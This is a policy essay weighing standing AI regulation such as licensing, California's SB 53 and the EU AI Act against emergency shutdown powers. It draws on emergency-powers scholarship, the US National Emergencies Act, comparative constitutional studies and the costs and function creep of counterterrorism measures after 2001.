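In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most efforts to prevent misuse should focus outside the models. They argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model does not have. A persuasive email, for example, might be marketing or the start of a fraud. They want defences where attacks occur, such as email filters and faster software repairs, along with institutions that can withstand shocks and adapt. They also think that limiting who may have powerful models would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and would leave society dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone.

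Kimi's 81% supports Narayanan and Kapoor, as does Rescorla's similar conclusion about sophisticated users. Resilience is weaker against biological threats. Developers designed Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but no Western regulator authorized one until December. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that DNA screening is itself a defence outside the model. They also support transparency and incident reporting, so they object less to a law like SB 53 than to licensing.

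Supporters of licensing think this leaves too much to chance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for frontier models and suggested licensing as one way to enforce them. California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). Supporters hope a strong middle tier would make emergencies rare, and aviation offers some support for this. American regulators certify every airliner design, and between 1979 and 2019 they grounded an entire type only three times. The third was the Boeing 737 MAX, and regulators had left much of its safety assessment to Boeing.

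If prevention reduces real threats but not false alarms, each alarm is less likely to be real, so officials should also demand more evidence before issuing an order. Suppose 1,000 incidents a year look serious and ten of them are real catastrophic threats, which gives each alarm a 1% chance of being real. If standing rules prevented eight of the ten, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. A government that is proud of its new safety agency might make the mistake of demanding less evidence instead.

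Critics of both approaches worry about harm to innovation and about regulatory capture, in which companies come to control their regulator. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would limit new governance to clear market failures and to cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back development. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a patchwork of state rules costly and self-defeating, and wants a single federal statute to override them. Both write for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

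Regulatory capture is a reasonable fear, because the companies with the most at stake also know the most. Khan describes audits and compulsory tests as a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold partly addresses this by exempting smaller developers from the heavier duties. Khan also warns that if Congress overrode state law before federal tests and definitions were ready, the state rules would disappear with no working replacement.

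### The EU's risk classes as a test

A middle tier could bring back the confusion that the two-track proposal tries to remove if legislators imposed duties meant for catastrophic threats on ordinary products. The EU AI Act is a good test because it covers nearly all AI, from video games to frontier models.

| Class | Examples | Main duties | Could the harm be catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | A ban | Rarely; the harm is mostly to people's rights |
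| High-risk uses | Sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring credit, safety components in power grids | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight | Rarely, except in infrastructure |
| Transparency cases | Customer-service chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that AI is involved | No |
| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | Almost none | No |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The largest models | Evaluation, mitigation, security, incident reports | Yes |

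The Act passes the structural test. Its duties aimed at catastrophe fall on the model's developer, so a shop that puts a chatbot on its website must tell customers that they are talking to a machine but need not assess biological weapons risk. SB 53 draws the same line differently. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53's focus on frontier models with the Colorado AI Act, which regulated "high-risk" systems and their uses. SB 53 also disregards risk from information available elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer's duties do not grow when its model repeats such information.

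The high-risk class includes both recruitment software and the safety systems of a power grid, and imposes largely the same duties on them. Those duties may well be right for recruitment, but for reasons of fairness, since biased software can keep thousands of people from getting a job. An official who read "high-risk" as a step below catastrophe would therefore misunderstand most of the class. The duties are also a real burden, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

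Thresholds based on computing power can also draw the line in the wrong place. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's (DLA Piper, 2025). As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number will cover more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. It will also miss some dangerous ones, such as a small model built specially for biology. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) points out that much recent progress has come from work done after the main training run, so a test of training scale alone is incomplete. California's SB 53 counts some of that later computing and requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year. The EU lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if it exceeds the threshold.

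The opposite error is a safety law so narrow that nobody is responsible for ordinary harm. Khan observes that OpenAI's plan defines safety as protection from catastrophe, which omits fraud, discrimination and privacy, and does not explain what would govern them. Xavier recommends sorting each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and how easily people could reverse a mistake, so that officials do not treat different harms alike. This sorting matters for trusted access. Requiring proof of identity from someone who wants a model to write working attack code is a modest burden on a few people. Requiring it from every chatbot user would apply a duty meant for catastrophe to an ordinary product and give the police a register of users to search in ordinary cases.

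## What an emergency power is and how it can be limited

Standing rules will not prevent every emergency, and sometimes an official will have only hours to decide whether to stop a system. An emergency power lets the official act before going through the usual proof and procedure. Ordinary law can also stop a product quickly, so the case for a new power depends on what existing powers cannot do.

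### Recalls, injunctions and licence refusals

A recall takes a product off the market because it is defective. Companies carry out most American recalls voluntarily. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order one, but it must normally give the company a hearing first, which may take months.

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. The fastest kind in US federal courts is the temporary restraining order. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side if the applicant shows that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A private applicant must normally put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, but the federal government is exempt.

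Anyone who proposes an emergency power over AI should explain why a restraining order would not be enough. One reasonable answer is that a judge needs a legal claim to rule on, and a company whose model has become dangerous may have broken no law. Another is that the evidence may be secret or highly technical, and few judges could assess it quickly.

A licence refusal stops a product before anyone uses it. The applicant has to show that the product is safe, and nobody loses a service they already rely on, so delay does much less harm. Officials can also withdraw a product already in use. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order, without a hearing, three days after the second crash.

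The FAA acted under an ordinary aviation statute, without a declared national emergency. A state of emergency is a formal declaration by a president or parliament that activates standby powers in other laws. Most scholarship on emergency powers concerns these declarations, and much of it deals with detaining suspects rather than with orders against companies.

### The seven elements

Anyone judging an emergency power can take it apart into seven elements. The table applies them to the 737 MAX order.

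| Element | Question to ask | The 737 MAX grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What must have happened or be about to happen, and how good must the evidence be? | Evidence that the two crashes were similar |
| Decision-maker | Who may issue the order, and must anyone else agree? | The acting head of the FAA |
| Scope | What may the order require, and of whom? | No flights by US airlines or in US airspace |
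| Duration | When does the order end if nobody does anything? | No end date; it lasted 20 months |
| Review | Who can overturn the order, and how soon? | A federal appeals court, if someone asked |
| Compensation | Who pays the people who lose by the order? | The government paid nothing; Boeing compensated airlines |
| Reporting | What must officials disclose afterwards, and to whom? | No set duty, though a House committee investigated |

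Whether an emergency order expires by default matters a great deal. A sunset clause requires an official who wants to keep an order to justify it again, instead of leaving everyone else to find a way to end it. But a strict time limit is not always better. The Boeing 737 MAX took 20 months to fix, and a grounding order that expired after 14 days would have put an unsafe aircraft back in the air unless the FAA had an ordinary power ready to replace the order.

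### Ackerman's escalating majorities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman looked for a legal category between war and crime. He argued in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that criminal law alone cannot reassure a country after a massacre, while a "war" on terrorism has no end, so neither would the powers it justifies. He proposed a short state of emergency in which the government could detain suspects without the usual evidence to try to prevent a second attack.

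The executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. The emergency would then lapse unless a simple majority of legislators approved it for two or three months. A two-month extension would then need 60% of the votes, the next 70%, and every later one 80%. After about six months, 21 of the 100 US senators could therefore end an emergency that the other 79 wanted to keep.

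Ackerman expected this "supermajoritarian escalator" to change behaviour well before the last vote. Legislators could support the emergency in the first weeks and oppose it later without looking weak. A president who would soon need the opposition's votes would use the powers more carefully. The president would also be tempted to hide embarrassing facts, so Ackerman would give opposition members a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. Opposition members would also lead a public inquest, due within a year of the emergency's end.

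Ackerman gave courts a smaller role. Judges would rarely question the declaration itself, but they would enforce the voting rules, and a detainee would get a hearing on the evidence after 45 to 60 days. The security services would have to compensate innocent detainees out of their own budgets, giving the services a reason to release people quickly. By contrast, in 1988 Congress awarded $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned in the Second World War. Ackerman calculated that, after interest, this came to $3.36 for each day of a two-year detention.

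Compensation would be harder to design for an AI shutdown. The losses from closing a widely used model could exceed the agency's budget. An agency that had to pay for the losses from its false alarms, but not for those from catastrophes it failed to prevent, would also act too rarely. Paying compensation from a general government fund would avoid that problem but give the agency less reason to be careful.

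Ackerman's trigger is the hardest part to apply to AI. He insisted on an actual attack because security services always report serious threats and keep the details secret, so a government could claim a "clear and present danger" at almost any time. He also rejected a fixed death toll, such as 1,000, and preferred to leave the judgement to politicians. But a power meant for catastrophic threats has to rely on prediction, which brings back the risk of manipulation that Ackerman wanted to avoid. So it matters a great deal whether anyone outside the executive sees the evidence.

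His distinction between relief and prevention is more encouraging. Relief after a disaster may involve quarantine or the seizure of property, and he thought governments were less likely to abuse these powers because they do not see the people affected as enemies. A shutdown order resembles quarantine more than detention, so by his reasoning it is less likely to be abused, unless the government is already in a dispute with the company.

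### The reply to Ackerman

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) doubted that reassurance was the right goal. If the public has good reason to be afraid, calming it removes the pressure on the government to fix the problem. They thought the most effective measures against terrorism were probably dull ones, such as translating and collating intelligence, which need "narrow but constant power" instead of broad power for a few months. Applied to AI, this argument supports the middle tier, because officials who test models all year will know more when a crisis begins than officials who only start testing then.

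Their second objection is that the first vote would be a weak filter. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall and escaped, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it was not an emergency, even though the attack was far smaller than 11 September. After several declarations that looked like false alarms in hindsight, the public might stop taking them seriously. Tribe and Gudridge also suppose, for the sake of argument, that attacks come every five years. With six months of emergency after each one, the country would spend a tenth of its time in a state of emergency.

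They also worried that if an emergency lies outside ordinary constitutional law, later courts will learn little from the abuses committed during it. They pointed to the Cold War, when American judges spent almost two decades working out how to argue about security and rights within ordinary law.

In *The Priority of Morality*, Cole (2004) objected on moral grounds to locking up people whom the government has no good reason to suspect. That objection is much weaker against an order that only switches off a computer system.

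Ackerman told his critics in *This Is Not a War* (2004) that the crisis to fear most was a second attack soon after the first. Tribe and Gudridge replied that in the almost three years since the 2001 attacks, terrorists outside Israel had either struck several targets at once or left long gaps between attacks. That is a good reply about bombings, but AI could change the pattern. A model that helped one group might give the same help to the next within days, and stopping the model quickly could then matter more than catching the first group.

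### Breaking the law openly or trusting the executive

Ackerman was also answering Oren Gross, a legal scholar who feared that courts would stretch the law to fit a crisis and not restore it afterward. The standard example is *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from part of the country. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for later governments to use.

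In 2003 Gross proposed leaving the law as it is. Officials could break the law if they believed that a catastrophe required it, as long as they openly admitted what they had done. The public, directly or through its representatives, would then approve the act or hold the officials responsible, perhaps in court. Gross expected officials to hesitate because they could not know the verdict in advance. Abraham Lincoln came close to following this model in 1861, when he suspended the right to challenge detention before a judge and defended his decision to Congress, which authorized the suspension in 1863.

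Ackerman objected that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up the panic that keeps them in power. A frightened public is also likely to approve almost anything that seemed to work. Gross's approach also has a practical problem when applied to AI. A soldier can detain someone illegally, but a company has no duty to obey an illegal order, and its lawyers may warn that customers could sue if it did. The approach would therefore work only if the company were willing or officials used force.

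Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, took almost the opposite view in their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*. They argued that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has the best information and can act quickly and secretly. In their view, governments always trade some liberty for security, and the right balance shifts when the threat grows. They saw no reason to expect officials to judge that balance worse in a crisis than in ordinary times. They also doubted that emergency powers ratchet upwards, since governments have dropped many wartime restrictions once the danger passed. They had defended an earlier version of the argument against the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet in *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004).

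Their point about speed is persuasive for the first hours or days, but much less so by the third month, when a judge has had time to read the evidence. *The Bound Executive*, a survey of over 100 countries during the 2020 pandemic, found that courts, legislatures and regional governments continued to constrain national leaders in many of them. Because a pandemic lasts for years, this is better evidence about long emergencies than about an overnight attack. The counterterrorism laws passed after 2001 are a better test of whether emergency powers recede after the panic subsides.

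### How the US limit lost its force

Congress tried to limit emergency powers by statute in the 1970s. According to Little, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four old declarations of emergency still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's over the bank crisis of 1933. Ackerman records that Harry Truman's Korean War declaration had also supplied the legal basis for an unrelated embargo against Cuba, which is a clear case of function creep.

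The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the four emergencies and set rules for new ones. The president can still declare one alone, but must publish the declaration, name the statutes to be used and report spending to Congress. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that the powers remain scattered through other laws. The Act does not define an emergency. The House rejected an amendment to define one, and another that would have required Congress to vote to extend any emergency beyond 30 days.

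The main check in the National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in both chambers, without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court removed that check in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, by holding that Congress cannot change people's legal rights unless it passes a measure through both chambers and presents it to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply. A resolution to end an emergency now goes to the president, who can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

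The amended Act has almost the opposite effect to Ackerman's escalator. In the escalator's last stage, 21 senators can end an emergency against the president's wishes, whereas under the Act 34 senators are enough to keep one in force. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

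Until 2019, presidents' self-restraint did much to limit the use of emergency powers. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five emergencies before then that were not declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law used mostly for sanctions. All five responded to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Goitein argues that the border in 2019 presented no such crisis.

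Annual renewal has become routine. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) counted 38 emergencies in force in February 2021, and The Preamble put the number at 48 in early 2026. The oldest on the Brennan Center for Justice's list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Trump renewed it in November 2025. These figures show that a yearly sunset clause achieves little when the official who wants the power can renew it alone. They don't measure abuse, because most of these emergencies impose sanctions on particular foreigners and have little effect on other people.

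Presidents have also begun to declare emergencies more often. A New York Times analysis, carried by The Spokesman-Review in August 2025, found that presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and the start of Trump's second term, and that the rate has been much higher since. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes another of Justice Jackson's warnings, from 1952, that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

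### The tariff ruling of February 2026

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the law does not authorize tariffs (Hickey (2026), in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The Court did not decide whether trade deficits were an emergency, so the ruling limits what a president may order under the law but barely affects when a president may declare an emergency.

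Court review also came late. The Supreme Court affirmed a lower court's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), but the tariffs had stayed in force during the appeals. By then the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a summary by the campaign group Leadership Now Project. A company that had to keep its model offline for a year while it fought its case might go out of business before it won.

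Within hours of the ruling, the administration announced replacement tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The ruling still made a difference because section 122, unlike IEEPA, caps such tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

### Evidence from other countries

In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built an index of how much power constitutions give governments in an emergency, based on six features of the emergency provisions. They also used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases, and found six types of emergency constitution.

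Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, then asked whether the stronger powers help. They used up to 1,511 observations from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and focused on natural disasters, whose severity they could control for. Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power suffered more deaths in comparable disasters. Basic human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary ones, and in autocracies political freedoms suffered badly after a disaster.

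Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths, and they thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But the result is a correlation, and countries with weak public services may also tend to write constitutions with strong executives. Earlier studies had conflicting results on human rights, and one linked tighter limits on the executive to more abuse.

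A limit can also fail because governments ignore it. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and judged 115 (13%) unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. Extra steps may tempt governments to skip them, or may create more rules to break. Either explanation is a reason for caution about adding votes. Ackerman had seen this danger in Poland's constitution, which allows only one extension, of 60 days. He thought an emergency that outlasted the legal limit would invite lawlessness, so he preferred requiring a larger majority for each extension to setting an absolute end date.

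Governments can also lawfully avoid the limits on emergency powers by using a different law with weaker limits. South Africa's constitution has a simple form of the escalator, requiring a 60% vote for later extensions of a state of emergency. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government used a disaster management statute instead. A minister extended the "state of disaster" month by month for just over two years, without a vote in parliament.

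Canada has come closer to making the limits work. Its Emergencies Act separates natural disasters, threats to public order, international emergencies and war, and sets a different renewal period for each. It requires compensation, approval by both houses of parliament and an inquiry afterwards. The government first invoked it in February 2022, against truck drivers blockading Ottawa and several border crossings. It ended the emergency after nine days, while the Senate was still debating whether to approve the powers. A year later the official inquiry concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test, but in January 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had not.

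## Costs of treating crime as catastrophe in counterterrorism after 2001

The third premise of the two-track argument is that emergency powers are costly when governments use them on ordinary crime, and that they tend to spread. Counterterrorism after 11 September 2001 is the best-documented test of this premise. Most terrorist plots in Western countries since then have been small, involving a few people with knives, guns or crude bombs, but governments prepared as if any of them might kill thousands. Auditors, judges and economists have since documented many of the costs.

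### How many attacks would justify the spending

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, asked how many attacks the extra American spending would have to stop to be worth the money. John Mueller is a political scientist and Mark Stewart an engineer who works on risk. They calculated the yearly benefit of a security measure as:

benefit = attacks a year that would otherwise succeed × loss from each attack × share of the risk removed

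A measure breaks even when its benefit equals its cost, so the number of attacks needed is:

attacks a year = cost ÷ (loss from each attack × share of the risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart put the cost of the added security at $75 billion a year. By 2009 the federal government was spending $50 billion a year more on homeland security and $15 billion more on intelligence than in 2001, and states and cities were spending another $10 billion. The total leaves out private security, airport queues and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They assumed that older police methods and a more watchful public removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%. This favors the new spending, because governments usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first. Mueller and Stewart began with a loss of $100 million per attack, roughly the damage that the car bomb left in Times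 Square in 2010 might have done if it had exploded.

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

That is more than four a day, each of which would have succeeded if nobody had done anything to prevent it. The new spending would stop 45% of them, or 750, and 750 attacks at $100 million each come to $75 billion. Larger attacks lower the number:

| Loss from one attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
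|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The Times Square bomb, had it worked | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | More than the London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About one a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb in central Manhattan | One every 30 years |

The counterterrorism spending pays for itself only if terrorism would otherwise cost the United States about $167 billion a year, whether through many small attacks or a few large ones. An attack like 11 September every ten years would cost an average of $20 billion a year, about an eighth of that amount.

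Terrorism has a heavy tail, so an average over quiet years may leave out the one attack that matters most, but the formula can include such an attack. If there were also a one in 100 chance each year of the nuclear bomb, the average loss would rise by $50 billion to $70 billion, which is still less than half of what would justify the spending. The spending would break even if the chance were one in 30. Mueller and Stewart reply that someone who believes the chance is that high should want the government to spend money on keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists, not tens of billions a year on guarding buildings.

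The 45% is an assumption that nobody can check, and a total may hide particular measures that were well worth having, as Mueller and Stewart acknowledge. The calculation also concerns budgets, but a legal power may cost the treasury almost nothing and still do harm. Airport security, for example, added delays and costs that led some short-haul passengers to drive, which is much more dangerous than flying. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this caused 500 extra road deaths a year. By comparison, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones in the years after 2001.

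### Agents moved off fraud

Counterterrorism also took investigators away from other crime. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Reprioritization Efforts* (2005) compared the FBI's work in fiscal years 2000 and 2004.

| | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working on traditional crime | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% |
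| Criminal cases opened | 62,782 | 34,451 | −45% |
| Financial crime cases opened | 17,402 | 10,463 | −40% |
| Criminal matters sent to federal prosecutors | 22,876 | 16,725 | −27% |
| Agents working on bank frauds under $100,000 | 111 | 20 | −82% |

The FBI had formally moved 1,143 posts away from traditional crime, but 2,190 agents stopped working on it. FBI officials told the auditors that the main reason for the difference was an instruction to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed. Under that instruction, a field office cannot let a weak terrorism lead wait while its agents finish a strong fraud case.

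The effect on crime is harder to establish. The auditors surveyed about 3,500 state and local police agencies, and most respondents had noticed little effect. On white-collar crime, 9% reported a negative effect, 61% no effect and 11% a positive one. In interviews, however, several local officials said that many small bank frauds were going uninvestigated because their own departments lacked the staff, expertise or jurisdiction. The auditors concluded that no other agency had substantially filled the gap.

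The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in *FBI Transformation* (2004) that the data were inconclusive on whether the FBI's shift to counterterrorism had affected enforcement against other federal crimes. Across all federal agencies, referrals of white-collar cases to prosecutors fell by about 6% between 2001 and 2003, while referrals of violent crime cases rose by 29%. The GAO warned that these were short-term indicators.

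Later research suggests that moving FBI resources to counterterrorism led to more fraud. *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement* (Nguyen 2021) compares FBI field offices, some of which shifted to counterterrorism much more than others, partly because of the size of the local Muslim population. Offices that shifted more also cut their white-collar referrals more, and wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions then rose more in their areas. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of any differences between areas that stayed constant, but other differences that arose after 2001 might still have affected the results.

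Nguyen's result does not really contradict the police survey. A police department that never handled wire fraud would not notice the FBI investigating less of it, but the victims would. Wire fraud also covers voice-cloning scams, so a government that moved its technical investigators to AI emergencies could again neglect the same crime.

### Powers that spread to other uses

The clearest numbers on function creep come from American search warrants. Police who search a home normally have to tell the owner at the time. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the 2001 attacks, let judges approve secret searches and delay telling the owner. ZNetwork's *Peekaboo I See You* reports that federal agents made only 47 such searches between September 2001 and April 2003, and it cites 3,970 requests from the 2010 report.

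By the fiscal year 2013 the number had reached 11,129. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions* sorts these requests by offence:

| Offence | Requests in fiscal 2013 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 9,401 | 84% |
| Fraud | 452 | 4% |
| Sex offences | 190 | 2% |
| Terrorism | 51 | 0.5% |
| All others | 1,035 | 9% |

Judges refused 11 of the 11,129 delayed-notice requests, a total that includes requests to keep an earlier search secret for longer. Terrorism accounted for a similarly small share of new warrants alone, at 39 of 6,480. Requests for new warrants had risen to 16,987 by fiscal year 2023, and drug offences still accounted for 72% of them, according to the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

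Defenders of these warrants can fairly say that section 213 never required a link to terrorism, that some courts had allowed secret searches before 2001, and that a judge still has to approve each one. Drug investigators may also have good reasons not to alert a whole network by searching one house. But Congress adopted this general police power in an emergency law, with the emergency as the main public argument, and exempted it from the sunset clause that covered many of the Act's other surveillance provisions.

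Section 44 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 let a senior officer authorize police to stop and search anyone in a given area without suspicion. Each authorization expired within 28 days, but London's police renewed theirs for the whole city continuously from 2001. In September 2003 officers used the power on Kevin Gillan, a student, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist, near a protest against an arms fair.

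After Gillan and Quinton lost in the British courts, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Case of Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010) that the stop and search power violated the right to respect for private life. An officer had only to consider an authorization "expedient", which meant helpful, not necessary. The judgment recorded that searches had risen from 33,177 in 2004–05 to 117,278 in 2007–08. Lord Carlile, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had found that none of the many thousands of searches had ever related to a terrorism offence. The court then refused to hear the government's appeal, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Stop and search powers under review as European Court reject UK appeal* (2010).

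The Icelandic case of 2008 is weaker evidence of misused counterterrorism powers than its reputation suggests. Iceland's government took over the failed bank Landsbanki that October, and the next day the British government froze nearly $4 billion of its assets, according to JURIST's *UK Treasury invokes anti-terrorism law to protect investors in Iceland bank* (2008). Ministers acted under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, and many Icelanders protested that they were not terrorists. However, Lib Dem Voice's *First they came for the Icelanders* points out that the part of the Act on freezing orders never mentions terrorism. The UK Treasury's *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) relied on a belief that foreigners had harmed or were likely to harm Britain's economy, which the Act allows as a ground.

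The order took effect ten minutes after the Treasury made it and almost two hours before Parliament received it, though both houses later approved it. The British government was reasonably trying to protect savers while a bank collapsed, and it arguably chose a sensible tool. The fault lay mainly in the drafting in 2001, when legislators put a power over economic harm into a law they were passing quickly because of a terrorist attack.

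On 13 November 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in Paris and Saint-Denis, and the French government declared a state of emergency. At the end of the month, just before a United Nations climate summit opened in Paris, it used its emergency powers to put 24 environmental activists under house arrest. Reilhac and De Clercq (2015), in *French Use Emergency Laws To Put Climate Activists Under House Arrest*, reported that the interior minister suspected them of planning violent protests. The emergency law allowed house arrest for anyone thought to threaten security or public order, so the government did not have to allege any link with terrorism. France's highest administrative court upheld the orders it reviewed that December.

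*France and the States of Emergency*, from the campaigning research institute TNI, adds that the authorities used emergency measures against trade unionists and groups that supported refugees. Parliament extended the emergency through six successive laws, according to a European Court of Human Rights judgment on the Czech legal site Mezisoudy. It ended on 1 November 2017. By then parliament had passed a law, dated 30 October, that made some of the powers permanent, as *The State of Emergency in France* records. These included powers to close places of worship and restrict the movements of individual suspects.

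### What the powers achieved

Function creep might be justified if the powers had stopped attacks. The most thorough public review of any of these powers covered the National Security Agency's collection of American telephone records under section 215 of the PATRIOT Act. The agency collected the numbers, times and lengths of a large share of calls in the country, but not their content. Edward Snowden's leak made the program public in June 2013.

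In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reported that it had not identified "a single instance" in which the NSA's telephone records programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States (quoted in Intelligence Community News, *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*). Careless use does not explain the poor results, because only 22 designated officials could approve a number for searching, and they needed a reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism. The board recommended that the government end the programme (quoted in beSpacific, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA*).

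Two of the board's five members dissented because they thought the majority's test was too narrow. They argued that records ruling out an American connection to a foreign plot let investigators concentrate elsewhere. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify almost any collection of data.

The broader argument for the post-2001 measures is that few large attacks followed. No terrorist attack in the United States since then has come near the scale of September 11. Rudy Giuliani, New York's mayor at the time, later recalled that security experts had expected dozens of attacks like it. Europe had worse years but also prevented many attacks. The French government told the European Court of Human Rights that the authorities foiled 32 planned attacks during the state of emergency, while five others succeeded and killed 92 people. Britain's security service said that it and the police had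 disrupted 43 late-stage plots between March 2017 and October 2024.

These figures show that the police and intelligence services stop real attacks, but not which powers made the difference. The 43 British plots all came after section 44 had gone, so the police could evidently disrupt plots without it. Mueller and Stewart quote Michael Sheehan, a former head of counterterrorism for New York's police, who believed that the most important work in the United States since 2001 had relied on abilities the country already had. Some of the changes, such as making it easier for police and intelligence officers to share information, had few drawbacks and may have helped a great deal.

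Deterrence is even harder to measure, because a plotter who gives up early leaves no record. Mueller and Stewart tried to set an upper limit. They calculated that the new measures must have prevented more than 3,000 American deaths a year if terrorism would have been an unacceptable risk, by the usual standards, without them. The plots that police exposed after 2001 would have killed far fewer people, even if all of them had succeeded. But exposed plots may be a poor sample, because tighter borders might have deterred capable terrorists. The chief planner of the 2001 attacks said his greatest difficulty had been getting his men into the country.

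Investigators can examine a particular power case by case, as the oversight board did, to find out whether it ever changed a result, and court reports can show who is subject to it. But nobody can rerun the decade after 2001 without the spending, and political incentives discourage cutting it to see what happens. Mueller and Stewart borrow the journalist James Fallows's argument that a politician who supports more security "can never be proven wrong", because the politician can credit the measures if nothing happens and call for more of them if something does.

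### Do emergency powers ratchet upwards?

Critics of emergency government often describe a ratchet, in which each crisis adds powers that never go away. Posner and Vermeule doubt this, arguing that the critics have not identified a mechanism. It is unclear why legislators, judges and voters could be frightened into accepting a power but could not later grow tired of it.

The later history of the post-2001 powers gives them some support:

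| Power | What became of it |
|---|---|
| US delayed-notice searches | Still in force, with 2.6 times as many warrant requests in 2023 as in 2013 |
| UK searches under section 44 | Home secretary restricted them in July 2010; Parliament substituted a narrower power in 2012 |
| UK freezing order on Landsbanki | Lifted in June 2009, after eight months; the power itself remains |
| US bulk telephone records | Congress banned bulk collection in June 2015 |
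| French state of emergency | Ended in November 2017, with some powers made permanent |

Two of the five powers ended almost entirely, which a strict ratchet would not allow, but this took years. London's police had been using section 44 for nine years when the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it, and the telephone programme had run secretly for more than a decade before Congress banned it. Congress acted then partly because section 215 was about to expire, so the sunset clause helped end the programme. The British 28-day limit and the yearly renewal of American emergencies had very little effect.

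A power can also spread to new targets without lasting long. France's emergency lasted less than two years, but the government used it against climate activists within the first three weeks. Posner and Vermeule's argument is about whether powers outlive a crisis, so it does not address harms during one, such as house arrest.

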